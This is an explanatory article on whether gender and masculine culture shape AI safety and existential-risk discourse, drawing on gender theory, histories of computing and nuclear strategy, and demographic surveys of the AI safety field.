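# Gender and masculinity in AI safety and existential risk discourse

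## What is claimed about masculinity and AI risk

Some AI researchers and company executives warn that advanced AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could wipe out humanity or permanently destroy most of its future prospects. Critics, including scholars of gender and technology, reply that the people giving these warnings are mostly men and that a masculine culture has shaped what they worry about. Some critics add that the fear of machines taking over reflects men's own wish to dominate. Such criticism goes back at least to 2016, when Kate Crawford, a researcher on the social effects of AI, wrote in the New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* that worry about superintelligent machines was a distraction from the sexism and racism already entering everyday algorithms.

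Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's ethical-AI team until 2020, criticized effective altruism in a 2022 Wired essay, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Gebru called it "an overwhelmingly white male group" and argued that its ideology was driving the research agenda in AI.

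Most of Gebru's evidence concerned money. Billionaires close to the movement had funded institutes and companies, the movement's career service ranked AI safety research and AI governance as the top two careers, and a workshop at a leading machine learning conference was advertising $100,000 in prizes for the best papers. Gebru wrote that "research priorities follow the funding" and argued that those priorities hurt marginalised groups already harmed by existing products. When a member reposted the essay on the movement's web forum, one reader dismissed such articles as bad-faith attacks. Another granted that Gebru had a good case about present harms but denied that investors' interests had captured safety research. Nobody in the thread disputed that the movement was mostly white and male.

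Gebru made one claim about who belongs to a movement and another about how the movement affects research, and the readers answered only the second. Arguments about masculinity and AI risk often follow this pattern, and keeping the claims separate requires a few definitions.

### The groups

AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, in practice mainly catastrophic harm. AI ethics is research and advocacy centred on present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and labour abuse. The distinction partly reflects how people customarily use the terms. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simplest definition of AI safety, which counts any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. This definition would include most of AI ethics, and they argue that it fits badly with how safety researchers and organisations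 talk.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly collaborate within their own field. Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, sorted them by keyword, and mapped who wrote with whom. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. The fields overlap more than this figure suggests, since about half of the authors with two or more papers had work matching both lists of keywords. Sources disagree about how hostile relations are. Roytburg and Miller count broad support for a 2023 call to pause AI research as common ground. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports outrage among AI ethics researchers at the 2023 open letters, and says that virtually all the critics complained of too little attention to current problems.

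Discussions of AI safety's background often mention effective altruism, the rationalist community and longtermism. Effective altruism is a large funder of the field. The rationalist community is the network around the website LessWrong, where members developed many of the arguments about AI takeover. Longtermism, which some people in both groups hold, is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. On this view, even a small chance of extinction matters a great deal because so many future lives would be lost.

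AI safety overlaps heavily with the rationalist and effective altruist communities, and insiders acknowledge this openly. *What were mistakes of AI Safety field-building?* (2025), a post on LessWrong, treats it as fact that the field emerged from them. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues, describes how the shared ideas spread through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. The philosopher Émile Torres, who with Gebru traces these movements back to eugenics, notes in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that the Centre for Effective Altruism shared offices for years with the institute of Nick Bostrom, a founder of longtermism. Much of this happened outside universities, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* recounts. Still, a person can work on AI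 safety without belonging to any of these circles, and many effective altruists work on global poverty instead.

Accelerationists openly oppose AI safety. They want developers to build AI as fast as possible and think safety worries mostly do harm. In *Effective obfuscation*, the writer Molly White nonetheless groups them with effective altruists, arguing that both assume enormously powerful AI is imminent and so draw attention away from exploited workers and biased algorithms.

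### Masculinity as norms and honours

Sociologists mostly use "masculinity" to mean a set of practices that a particular setting expects, teaches and rewards, rather than the everyday sense of a quality that men have. In *Hegemonic Masculinity*, Connell and Messerschmidt (2005) insist that masculinity is not fixed in the body or in anyone's personality. They cite studies of masculinities that people with female bodies enact, and note that middle-class women may adopt parts of the dominant masculine style to build professional careers. The number of men in a workplace is therefore separate from how masculine its norms are. For example, an office where half the staff are women could still promote the people who interrupt most.

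Raewyn Connell and several colleagues in Australia developed the idea of hegemonic masculinity in the early 1980s, partly from a field study of inequality in high schools. Hegemonic masculinity is the most honoured way of being a man in a given time and place. It ranks other men below it and makes the subordination of women look legitimate. "Hegemony", a term from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, means dominance that a group wins through culture, institutions and persuasion, though force may support it. Few men need to live up to the ideal. Connell used the word "complicit" for the position of men who benefit from it without acting it out.

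One of the men Connell studied was a champion of Australian "iron man" surf contests, whom many people admired as a model of manhood. A critic, Donaldson, observed that the champion's fame kept him from doing what his friends thought manly, such as driving drunk and getting into fights. Connell and Messerschmidt accept this and reply that public models of manhood usually contain such contradictions.

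Their 2005 article revised the concept. They kept the core claims that there are several masculinities and that these form a hierarchy resting largely on consent. They dropped the idea that a single worldwide pattern of men's power over women explains every form of masculinity, along with the habit of describing masculinity as a list of traits. They also asked for more attention to what women do, to bodies, to conflict and change within the dominant pattern, and to geography. A masculine ideal may be local to one organisation, regional (common to a whole culture or country), or global. The distinction matters for AI because a finding about the manners of one research office in California is weak evidence about the ideals of the technology industry, and even weaker evidence about those of the West.

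The standing criticism of hegemonic masculinity is that the concept can be stretched to fit anything. Martin objected that some writers use it for one fixed type of man and others for whatever type is dominant at the time. Whitehead asked whether the hegemonic man was John Wayne or Leonardo DiCaprio, Mike Tyson or Pelé, or all of them at different times. Critics also worry that the concept is used circularly, with writers labelling things that men do "masculinity" and then citing masculinity as the reason men do them. Connell and Messerschmidt concede that both faults are common in the literature but deny that the concept requires either. Messerschmidt defended it again in *The Salience of "Hegemonic Masculinity"* (2019), arguing that many readers had misinterpreted it and that its essential element is the legitimation of unequal gender relations.

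*Interacting with Masculinities* (Seaborn, 2023) reviewed 126 papers from the main conference on human-computer interaction that used the idea of masculinity in some way. Only four defined it explicitly, and 81 did not define it even implicitly. Several used the phrase "hegemonic masculinity" without citing a source. These figures are a little unfair to the field, since masculinity was a main topic in just 14 of the papers. But they suggest that anyone who calls AI safety masculine should name the conduct that earns honour there and show who is ranked lower as a result. Otherwise bluster and cool calculation will both count as evidence for the claim.

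### What "dominance" can mean

"Dominance" causes as much trouble, because it has at least three meanings in this debate.

Masculinity can refer to a social structure in which some groups hold power over others, regardless of what their members feel. Cave (2020) uses it this way in *The Problem with Intelligence*, which traces how European and American thinkers from Aristotle onwards justified the rule of men over women, and of colonisers over the colonised, by the rulers' supposedly superior minds. Cave suggests that people who have absorbed this history will expect a more intelligent machine to enslave them, and that affluent white men have the most to lose from such a machine because a claim to superior intelligence has justified their own position.

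Some claims about masculinity and AI risk concern a personal motive, the wish to command others. Kielos-Marçal (2024), in *Why men shouldn't control artificial intelligence*, argues that male billionaires such as Elon Musk assume a superintelligent machine would conquer everything around it because that is what they would do. Cave's explanation does not require this wish, since even a gentle professor could fear losing rank. Connell and Messerschmidt caution against inferring the gender structure from the personal power that individual men exercise over women.

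In a third use, psychologists measure social dominance orientation, which is how far a person favours hierarchy between groups, with a questionnaire that asks how strongly they agree or disagree with statements on the subject. Both women and men can score high or low. The score measures an attitude, which may not match a person's rank or behaviour.

Critics who speak of a "dominance culture" seldom say whether they mean a habit of thought, a social structure, a motive or a situation. Kielos-Marçal describes a tendency to see all relationships as relationships of domination, so that AI can only be a servant or a master. That is a habit of thought, though she explains it by a structure, patriarchy, and illustrates it with one man's motives. Others also use the word "dominance". Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener about "the dominance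 of the machine". Wiener was describing a situation that comes nearer as machines grow more capable. The article adds a motive by interpreting his warning as being about machines that seek to reverse human control.

### Five claims

With the terms in place, the dispute divides into five claims.

- The composition claim is that the people in AI safety are mostly men. Gebru's remark about a white male group is the usual example, although strictly it describes effective altruism.
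- The culture claim is that the field's norms and status order are masculine, whoever is in it. Cave offers a possible mechanism for AI generally: academic fields that prize raw brilliance have fewer women, and prominent figures in AI keep proclaiming the supreme importance of intelligence.
- The agenda claim is that this composition and culture affect which dangers people study and fund. Aavik, Collinson and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Men's Domination of AI and Deepfake Technology*, argue that worry about AI dwells on machines seizing control while the power of men in technology organisations, and its bearing on the safety of women and girls, goes neglected.
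- The projection claim is that the fear of AI takeover attributes a male drive for dominance to machines. Kielos-Marçal's account of Musk is an example, and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who was still disputing takeover scenarios in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), has spoken of an "alpha-male" psychology.
- The debunking claim is that the belief in AI catastrophe is unwarranted because of where it comes from. Wallens (2026), in *Red Lines*, holds that extinction warnings from the technology industry conceal reactionary aims and rest on a patriarchal and white supremacist worldview.

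The projection claim was familiar enough by 2018 to be parodied. *Super-Frankenstein and the Masculine Imaginary*, which Boghossian, Lindsay and Pluckrose wrote under a false name, argues that straight white men fear superintelligence because they expect it to subordinate them as they have subordinated others. It was one of twenty hoax papers the three wrote to expose weak standards in gender studies and neighbouring fields. The journal *Feminist Theory* was still reviewing it when the hoax came to light, and the hoaxers say that the reviewers had asked only for cuts and formatting changes. The hoax is evidence about one journal's refereeing and doesn't show whether the projection claim is right.

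People who accept one of the five claims often go on to accept the next, but each needs its own evidence. The claim about composition is the easiest to check, by counting people after deciding whether the field includes forum members and company executives or only researchers. A count cannot establish the claim about culture, because a field could be nearly all male through recruiting from computer science without especially honouring masculine conduct, and a field with many women could still honour little else. Evidence about culture has to come from observing people at work, from interviews and testimony, and from records of who gets credit, and it has to concern gender in particular. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on fieldwork by Ahmed and colleagues to describe close-knit networks, shared jargon, and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. Insular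 groups of women also have these traits, so the traits alone do not show that a culture is masculine.

Even if the field's culture is masculine, it might study the same dangers that any other group would. To support the claim that masculinity shapes the research agenda, a researcher would need comparisons, such as whether women and men in the field choose different problems, or whether priorities change when the funders or staff change. Evidence that the field neglects some harms would not be enough, because the neglect could have other causes. *Whose Safety?* (2026) argues that the safety frameworks of the leading AI companies converge on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and leave out harms that people already suffer. The paper's concern is anti-Black racism, and the omission it describes could equally come from commercial interest, the tastes of a few donors,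 or a considered judgement that extinction matters more.

An agenda that favours AI takeover over algorithmic bias does not show that anyone is projecting their own desire to rule onto machines, since donors could have chosen it for many other reasons. The projection claim concerns what people fear about AI. Close reading can test whether texts on AI risk describe machines as wanting to rule, and philosophical analysis can test whether the argument that AI could take over depends on that desire. Surveys could also help, for instance by showing whether people who favour hierarchy fear AI more than others do.

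Proving that fears about AI come from projection would not settle whether those fears are warranted. A thief who assumes that everyone steals may live among thieves. To show that a belief is unwarranted, a critic also needs a philosophical argument that its source would have produced it whether or not it was true, and that believers have no independent grounds for it. Wallens makes one argument about ideology and another that the experts cannot say how machines would carry out the extinction they predict. The second argument does not depend on the experts' gender. Debunking arguments need not involve gender either. A column in the New Statesman (2023) suggested that AI companies might exaggerate the danger to justify keeping their algorithms private and to raise their share prices. Someone can also accept the claims about the field's composition, culture and agenda, regret what they describe,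 and still think that the danger is real. Whether it is real depends on evidence about AI systems and the people who deploy them, which the field's demographics and writing do not provide.

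## Historical and field studies of masculinity in computing and nuclear strategy

Sociologists and historians have studied masculine norms in several occupations close to AI safety, including engineering, programming and nuclear strategy. They watched people at work, interviewed them, or read employers' hiring records, which is the kind of evidence that claims about a field's culture need. Nearly all this research predates the dispute about AI catastrophe, so few of the researchers had a stake in it.

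### Skill in printing and engineering

For *Brothers* (1983), the British sociologist Cynthia Cockburn interviewed compositors, the men who set type for London's newspapers. They had long worked with hot metal on Linotype machines, and their unions had kept women out of the apprenticeships. When newspapers brought in computerised typesetting, the compositors had to use keyboards laid out like a typewriter's. Many hated the change, partly because they thought of typing as women's work. Cockburn accepted that the old craft required real knowledge, but argued that the men's status also rested on their power to decide who could acquire it.

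The conflict also affected which machines printers used. In the nineteenth century, one rival to the Linotype had a separate device for sorting used type, which employers could hire girls to operate on low wages. The compositors favoured the Linotype, which melted the type down, so no one had to sort it. For *Machinery of Dominance* (1985), Cockburn visited clothing factories, warehouses and hospital X-ray departments that had recently installed computerised equipment. Women often operated the equipment, but nearly all the people who designed and repaired it were men.

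In *Feminism Confronts Technology* (1991), the sociologist Judy Wajcman drew on cases like these to argue that machines and masculinity shape each other. Men's interests influence which machines companies build, and skill with those machines becomes part of what people admire in men. The word "technology" contributes to this link because it brings to mind cars and weapons more readily than ovens and sewing machines. Wajcman's *TechnoFeminism* (2004) kept this account and rejected both the view that technology is male by nature and the hope that the internet alone would free women from gender hierarchy.

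The process that these writers describe has four steps:

1. People in a trade decide which parts of the work count as skilled.
2. They credit those parts to men, and describe what women do as routine or as a natural knack.
3. Employers and designers build the division into apprenticeships, entrance tests, working hours and machines.
4. Newcomers later find men doing the skilled work and conclude that men are naturally suited to it.

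No one has to intend the final result, and most of the steps leave evidence that a historian can check.

In fieldwork published in the 2000s, Wendy Faulkner studied how engineers who design buildings maintain a division between technical and social work from day to day. Much of their job was dealing with other people, yet many described calculation and hardware as the real engineering. Because people tend to associate technical matters with men and social ones with women, this ranking made men look like the more authentic engineers. Colleagues noticed women in these offices as women but overlooked them as engineers. Many men did not fit the "nuts and bolts" image either, which is consistent with Connell's point that few men live up to the ideal of hegemonic masculinity.

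### How programming became a male occupation

In *Making Programming Masculine* (2010), the historian Nathan Ensmenger applied a similar analysis to computing and argued that programming began as low-status women's work and later took on a masculine identity. In the 1940s, six women set up calculations on the ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, and their managers expected the job to be nearly clerical. In the first American textbook on computing, Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann assigned the "head-work" to a scientist who planned the calculation and the "hand-work" to a coder who translated the plan for the machine.

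This division soon broke down. Early computers were so slow and had so little memory that getting a program to run at all took ingenuity, and during the 1950s programmers gained a reputation as eccentric geniuses practising a "black art".

By the 1960s employers were so short of programmers that one New York firm tested prisoners at Sing Sing. About 80% of employers relied on aptitude tests, and in 1967 alone more than 700,000 people took IBM's. In some ways the tests helped women, since many firms tested all their employees, including secretaries. But some questions required formal training in mathematics, which men were more likely to have, even though much of the industry had decided that business programming did not need it. Fraternities also passed around stolen copies of the tests.

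Ensmenger thinks the personality profiles did more damage. The System Development Corporation wrote the software for the American air-defence system and in 1956 employed almost three-fifths of the world's programmers. Two of its psychologists, Dallis Perry and William Cannon, gave programmers a 400-question inventory that asked whether they liked, disliked or felt indifferent to jobs, activities and types of people. The answers mostly resembled those of other white-collar professionals. The one striking difference was what Perry and Cannon called "their disinterest in people", which they later found among women programmers too. Employers began to look for this trait when hiring. A 1970 review reported that only four occupational groups scored higher than programmers on masculinity.

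Ensmenger considers three explanations for the male bias in these tests. The first is that good programmers need traits that are more common in men, but he finds little evidence for this. The second is that employers designed the tests to keep women out. He prefers the third, that employers used the tests because they were cheap, even though critics were already pointing out that they predicted performance badly. The tests selected unsociable, mathematically minded men, whose presence then convinced people that programmers should be like that.

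Programmers could often use the expensive early computers only at night, when some companies barred women from the building. The technical reason for night work disappeared, but programmers continued to admire colleagues who stayed up until morning.

Other historians have disputed parts of this account. In *Dynamics of Gender Bias in Computing* (2021), Thomas Misa, who edited the book in which Ensmenger's chapter appeared, used first names to estimate the share of women among more than 50,000 people on the membership and attendance lists of computing organisations. Women made up 7.6% of the Association for Computing Machinery's named members in 1948. Their share in several groups of computer users grew slowly through the 1960s and 1970s, and their share of the whole American computing workforce reached 38% in the mid-1980s before falling sharply. By these figures, women were entering computing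 during the decades when, according to the disputed account, men pushed them out.

Misa also checked Ensmenger's statement that women were close to 30% of programmers in the late 1960s. The source, a 1974 industry newsletter, mentions women on only two pages, one of which concerns a single programming group at IBM.

Misa concedes that only one of the user groups in his lists comes close to a representative sample, and conference attendees may have been more senior than the average programmer. The association's later membership rolls probably undercount women, because from 1965 it required a four-year degree, at a time when male students outnumbered women by almost two to one. Even so, no systematic data show that women were a third or a half of early programmers. In the 1970 American census, they made up 22.5%.

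*Masculinity and the Machine Man* (Haigh 2010) treats corporate programming as a continuation of older punched-card office work. If men already held the better jobs in punched-card departments, corporate programming did not need to change from a female occupation into a male one.

Ensmenger's central claim still partly holds despite these criticisms, because it concerns ideals. He writes that a discipline can become masculine without all its practitioners being male, and in *The Cult of Masculinity in Computing* (2014) he says that programming "was originally envisioned as women's work", which could be true even if most of those hired were men. Misa's counts do not measure ideals, but they show that whatever happened to the culture in the 1960s and 1970s did not stop the share of women from rising for about twenty years. Misa suspects that culture mattered later, when personal computers,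 video games and films about nerds spread the image of the computer expert as a young man.

The counts also vary by subfield, which makes it risky to generalise about computing as a whole. *Women's Participation in Computing* (Misa, 2024) reports that women wrote less than 10% of the research in some of the association's special interest groups and more than 40% in others. *Dynamics of Gender Bias in Software Engineering* (Misa, 2025) finds a dozen years between 1976 and 2010 in which the leading software engineering conference had a statistically significant shortage of women authors. If subfields of one discipline can differ this much, researchers cannot assume that AI safety inherited its culture from computer science.

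### What early AI counted as intelligence

In *Artificial Knowing* (1998), Alison Adam, a British scholar of computing, asked whose knowledge AI researchers had treated as intelligence. She examined two ambitious projects, Cyc and Soar. Cyc began in 1984, and its builders tried to give a computer common sense by writing down huge numbers of everyday facts. Soar was a general problem-solving program that drew on the psychology of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon.

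Adam argued that Cyc's builders had entered their own beliefs as if everyone shared them. Soar was based on a theory of thinking drawn from experiments in which a few male college students solved logic problems, number puzzles and chess positions. She thought both projects had treated a narrow group as representative of the human mind in general.

Both projects also focused on facts and rules, which philosophers call "knowing that". They mostly left out "knowing how", the bodily skill used to settle a crying baby or turn a patient in bed. Women have traditionally done much of the work that needs this skill, so leaving it out favoured the knowledge that society credits to men, whether or not anyone meant to exclude women.

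Her account shows that researchers' assumptions about the mind affected what they built, which makes it more relevant to the agenda claim than a count of staff would be. It's harder to show that gender caused the omission. In the 1960s and 1970s, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had already criticised AI for ignoring the body, and his argument didn't rely on gender. Today's language models also differ from Cyc because they learn from text written by enormous numbers of people.

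Adam's question about which knowledge counts still applies to AI research. *Whose Safety?* found that 93.8% of peer-reviewed AI safety papers relied on automated metrics, against 68.5% of AI ethics papers, and that only about 1% of the safety papers studied people. It warns that this excludes most of the evidence of harm to Black communities. Disciplinary habit alone could explain the pattern, since 97.1% of the safety papers appeared at machine learning and language-processing venues, where researchers normally test models against benchmarks. An argument like Adam's could also attribute the pattern to a masculine preference for measurement, but these figures don't establish that.

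### Cohn among the nuclear strategists

The closest precedent for studying gender among people who work on existential risk comes from nuclear strategy. In the summer of 1984, Carol Cohn, an American feminist scholar, was one of 48 college teachers, ten of them women, who attended a two-week workshop on nuclear weapons and arms control. The lecturers were "defense intellectuals", civilian experts who moved between universities, think tanks and government, and who supplied the theory behind American nuclear policy.

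Cohn spent a year as a participant observer at a university centre, which had invited her to stay after a workshop it ran. She attended lectures, talked with analysts, and interviewed graduate students at the beginning, middle and end of their training. *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987) describes what she heard and how it changed her.

Carol Cohn had expected the defense intellectuals she studied to be cold-blooded men, and found that she liked many of them, but their language shocked her. They called bombs that released more of their energy as blast and less as radiation "clean bombs", dead civilians "collateral damage", and an attack on cities a "countervalue" attack. Sexual imagery was everywhere, and nobody seemed embarrassed by it. Lecturers discussed "deep penetration" and the need to harden missiles, and a professor described India's first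 nuclear test as the country losing its virginity. Another faculty member illustrated deterrence with his threat to break his teenage son's arm if the boy turned on the television again.

Other terms made the weapons sound domestic. Sailors on a Trident submarine called the missile compartment "the Christmas tree farm", and the president's yearly plan for producing warheads was known as "the shopping list".

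Cohn then learned the language and enjoyed it. The acronyms were quick and funny, and using them made her feel like an insider and gave her a sense of control. The more she talked this way, the less nuclear war frightened her. She thought this was partly because the vocabulary reflected the perspective of the people who would use the weapons. It had terms for keeping communications working after an attack but none for what a burned survivor sees.

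Cohn's best-known claim is that the language made some concerns impossible to express. When she asked well-informed questions in plain English, the men responded as though she were ignorant or simple-minded. When she switched to jargon, they gave her long, detailed answers, but she could not say what worried her. The nearest term to "peace" was "strategic stability", which meant a balance in the numbers and types of weapons. Anyone who said "peace" sounded like a soft-headed activist. Eventually Cohn could spend days discussing nuclear weapons without thinking of the people they would burn.

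She concluded that replacing the euphemisms would not help much, because the theory itself was about weapons. She quoted an argument that a world of single-warhead missiles would be stable. Destroying one enemy missile in its silo takes about two warheads, so a country that fired 1,000 missiles would destroy only about 500. According to the argument, "The aggressor ends up worse off than the aggressed." This is correct as a count of the missiles left, but absurd once people are counted, since hundreds of warheads have just exploded in the other country.

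Cohn warned against explaining this imagery through the men's psychology. Feminists had often suggested that "missile envy" drove the arms race, an explanation she had always found "uncomfortably reductionist". She wrote that "Individual motivations cannot necessarily be read directly from imagery", because the imagery came from a wider culture, including the advertisements in military magazines. She preferred to ask how the imagery helped people do their work. An officer once invited her group to reach through a hole and pat a missile. She noted that people pat babies and pets, so patting the missile made a terrible weapon seem small and harmless.

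She does not follow the warning consistently. She mentions "sexual possession" when she discusses patting, and in her conclusion she finds homoerotic excitement and heterosexual domination beneath the experts' claim to objectivity. Early in the article she says that the experts' language shapes the American nuclear project, but by the end she believes that it mostly provided cover for decisions officials had made for other reasons. If the later view is right, changing the way strategists talked would have done little to slow the arms race.

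The evidence about gender in Cohn's article is more limited than its fame suggests. The centre she studied was almost entirely male apart from the secretaries, and many of the metaphors concerned men's power over women and children. But Cohn reports that both women and men, and both doves and hawks, learned the language and enjoyed it. Abstraction and euphemism also occur in occupations with many women, such as medicine.

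Cohn's later essay, from 1993, has better evidence for a link. A physicist told her about a meeting in which he and his male colleagues revised an estimate of immediate deaths from 36 million to 30 million and were pleased with the result. He blurted out that they were talking about 30 million human beings. Nobody answered or looked at him, and he told Cohn that he "felt like a woman". In this story, a group punishes a man for expressing concern, and he experiences this as a loss of masculine standing. It is a single anecdote, but it is the kind of evidence that the culture claim needs.

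Scholars still use Cohn's article. Larkin (2025), in *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals—Revisited*, describes how Cohn's article influenced her career and considers its relevance to the present nuclear age.

### Easlea's psychological explanation

In *Fathering the Unthinkable* (1983), Brian Easlea, a physicist who turned to the history of science, traced the nuclear arms race to a masculine desire to penetrate and master nature. He thought this desire had been present in science since the seventeenth century, and that scientists imagined nature as female. He also thought men envied women's power to give birth and tried to match it through invention. He used Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, in which a man makes a living creature without a woman, as a parable.

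Easlea collected many examples of birth imagery from the bomb projects, and Cohn draws on them. People at Los Alamos called the atomic bomb "Oppenheimer's baby". In early tests, scientists said they hoped for a boy, meaning a bomb that worked. Edward Teller announced the first successful hydrogen bomb with a telegram that read "It's a boy."

The telegrams are good evidence of what these men found natural to say, but weak evidence of why governments built the bomb. The American project began during a war, when its scientists feared that Germany would build one first, and the Soviet Union had an obvious reason to follow. People also talk about giving birth to novels and companies, and this usually doesn't reflect envy of mothers. Easlea's explanation would gain support if scientists who used more of this imagery had pushed harder for new weapons, or if projects with different imagery had gone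 differently, but a collection of quotations cannot test either prediction. The projection claim about AI takeover has the same structure, so it also needs evidence beyond imagery.

### What field studies can show

A year at one centre can reveal how a norm works. Cohn could see what happened to a person who said the wrong word and compare students' views at different points in their training. An analyst might never have mentioned either in a questionnaire, since people stop noticing their own jargon. Cohn says she stopped noticing it within weeks.

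Cohn's study cannot show how common the norm is. She observed mainly one centre, with shorter visits to military bases, and she opposed American nuclear policy before she arrived. Another observer might have remembered different jokes. Researchers would need a larger sample and a comparison group to find out whether strategists everywhere talked like this, or whether men did so more than women with the same training.

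The strategists' culture had no bearing on whether nuclear weapons were dangerous. One MX missile could carry ten warheads with a combined explosive power some 250 to 400 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Official estimates of the deaths from a "surgically clean" strike against weapons ranged from 2 million to 50 million. The range was wide because the estimates rested on different assumptions, and a group's culture may well influence which assumptions its members find reasonable. But finding the most accurate estimate required examining the assumptions about targets, fallout and population, and the analysts' sexual jokes were not evidence about any of these.

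Cohn argued that masculine norms made nuclear experts too calm about a real danger. Critics of AI safety often argue nearly the reverse, that a masculine culture makes men too frightened of machines. Both could be right about their own cases. If so, an outsider cannot tell from a group's masculine culture whether its members exaggerate a danger or play it down.

The precedent may be more useful as a warning to people who want to reduce a risk from inside the institutions that create it. Cohn describes getting excited about a new strategic argument for promising never to use nuclear weapons first, then realising a day or two later that she had forgotten the moral argument. She also found that proposals she had thought were far apart shared assumptions she rejected, such as the aim of managing the arms race rather than ending it. An AI safety researcher at a company that builds advanced AI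 could drift in the same way, from asking whether anyone should build a system to asking only how to build it more safely. Fieldwork could test whether this happens and whether gender has anything to do with it.

### Fieldwork on AI safety

Recent fieldwork on AI safety includes little about gender. No one seems to have published a study of an AI safety organisation or a leading AI laboratory comparable to Cohn's account of her year among nuclear strategists.

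The best-known study is still *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues. It examines how the community develops and maintains itself, but its research question does not cover gender. The paper opens with an imagined undergraduate who joins a student group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models, and keeps up with safety research on the forums. The researchers say this path closely resembles one that real people follow.

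A historian like Ensmenger would ask who drops out along that path and what the community's career advisers and prize judges reward. A community can unintentionally select for a type of person at each of these points, as employers did with the aptitude tests. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* highlights another finding, that a fairly small group has an outsized influence on policy, and proposes rules that would make the group's claims easier for outsiders to check.

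Ahmed's other work also focuses on subjects other than gender. The summary of a podcast interview, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, emphasises the community's sense of urgency and American fear of China. A talk notice from CITP, Princeton University's centre for technology policy, describes a follow-up project on the working practices of AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. It could produce evidence about gender if the researchers look for it. The anthropologist Mollie Gleiberman has studied the rationalists and effective altruists, and her comment in *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025) is about money and institutions. She says the movements built a well-funded network to spread and validate their ideology.

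In several studies, researchers interviewed people in the field about their opinions and methods. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), the interviewer asked 17 experts a standard list of questions, beginning with what they expected the first human-level AI to look like. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) combines a survey with interviews to find out whether safety and ethics researchers think research on human beings suits their work, and what hinders it. Such interviews record what people are willing to tell a researcher, so they are a poor way to learn how people behave in meetings, such as who interrupts whom.

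The questions in *The Seeker's Game*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, are closer to Cohn's interest in what people cannot say. Its author visited Berkeley in February 2023 and asked members of the movement when they had found it difficult to voice an opinion, which topics social pressure made hard to think about, and whether anything in the community alienated them. The author formally interviewed fewer than ten people, too few to establish a pattern, but a researcher could ask a larger group of women and men the same questions and compare their answers.

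In *Abstracted Away* (2026), three researchers describe feeling alienated in computational AI research, a wider field than AI safety. They looked for colleagues who would treat their concerns as respectable research, and found them in a group of technology critics around Stanford's Graduate School of Education. After a reading group there on Gebru and Torres's paper about eugenics and AI, the three tried to work out why the discussion had felt so different. As in Cohn's account, a research community's norms affected which concerns members could comfortably raise. But the three describe their own experience after they had already come to feel like outsiders, and a field study would also have to follow people who did not feel alienated.

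## Who works on AI risk, and whether it changes what is studied

Recent surveys support the claim that most people in AI safety are men, with men's share ranging from 60% in one sample of effective altruists to 84% in one of AI safety researchers. It is less clear whether this imbalance is unusual for a technical field, or whether it affects which dangers people study.

### Head counts

The broadest count comes from effective altruism's 2024 survey, in which 68.8% of respondents who gave a gender were men and 26.3% were women. Men's share was 75.9% in 2014 and has stayed between 66% and 71% since 2018. Just over 2,000 people took part in 2024, but they volunteered, and nobody has a full list of effective altruists to compare them with. The survey's organisers suspect that less committed members often don't answer.

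Many effective altruists work on global poverty or animal welfare. Technical AI safety appears to be more male than effective altruism as a whole. In 2024 AE Studio, a technology company that also does AI alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and found that 84% were men, who outnumbered women by almost nine to one. It also surveyed about 250 effective altruists who did no technical alignment work, and 60% of them were men.

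AE Studio recruited nearly everyone through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and promised to donate $40 for each eligible reply. This method reaches people who read the forums, including some senior ones, and 18% of the researchers said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. It would miss a university safety researcher who has never visited either site. The difference between two estimates for the same movement in the same year, 60% and 68.8%, gives some idea of how much the choice of sample matters. AE Studio left technical alignment researchers out of its sample of effective altruists, which probably accounts for part of that difference.

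LessWrong's readers are also mostly male. According to *2022 Survey Results*, 11.5% of respondents to that year's reader survey were female. Only 186 people responded, compared with 3,083 in 2016, so the figure represents about 21 women and has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

The newest figures come from MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 people with AI safety mentors in each cohort. *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* covers four MATS cohorts up to summer 2026. Across these cohorts, the share of women among applicants who completed the form and gave a gender rose from 24% to 31%. If applicants are a guide to who will work in the field, AI safety is slowly becoming less male.

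Public statements are a poor guide to how many men and women work on AI risk, because organisers seek out famous signatories. The best-known signatories of the 2023 statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority were men, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Sam Altman, but so are the best-known people who dismiss the danger, such as Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Marc Andreessen. Several of the most prominent critics from AI ethics are women, including Gebru, Crawford and the linguist Emily Bender. Anyone who attributes the fear of AI takeover to the number of men in the field has to explain why so many prominent men in the same industry don't share it.

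### Comparison groups

AI safety recruits heavily from computing, so the natural comparison is with other people who do technical work on AI. LinkedIn has published several figures from its members' profiles. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance magazine, reports an analysis of about 15,000 companies in 27 countries. Electronic Specifier's *What price do we pay if women aren’t helping to build AI?* gives figures for people hired in the United States in 2025. Fortune (2025) covers a count of company directors in California, and the World Economic Forum (2025) gives a figure for all of science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM).

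| Group | Women's share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI roles at AI companies | 27% | Carrier Management |
| AI roles at other companies | 31% | Carrier Management |
| Executive positions in the AI industry (women with AI backgrounds) | 13% | Carrier Management |
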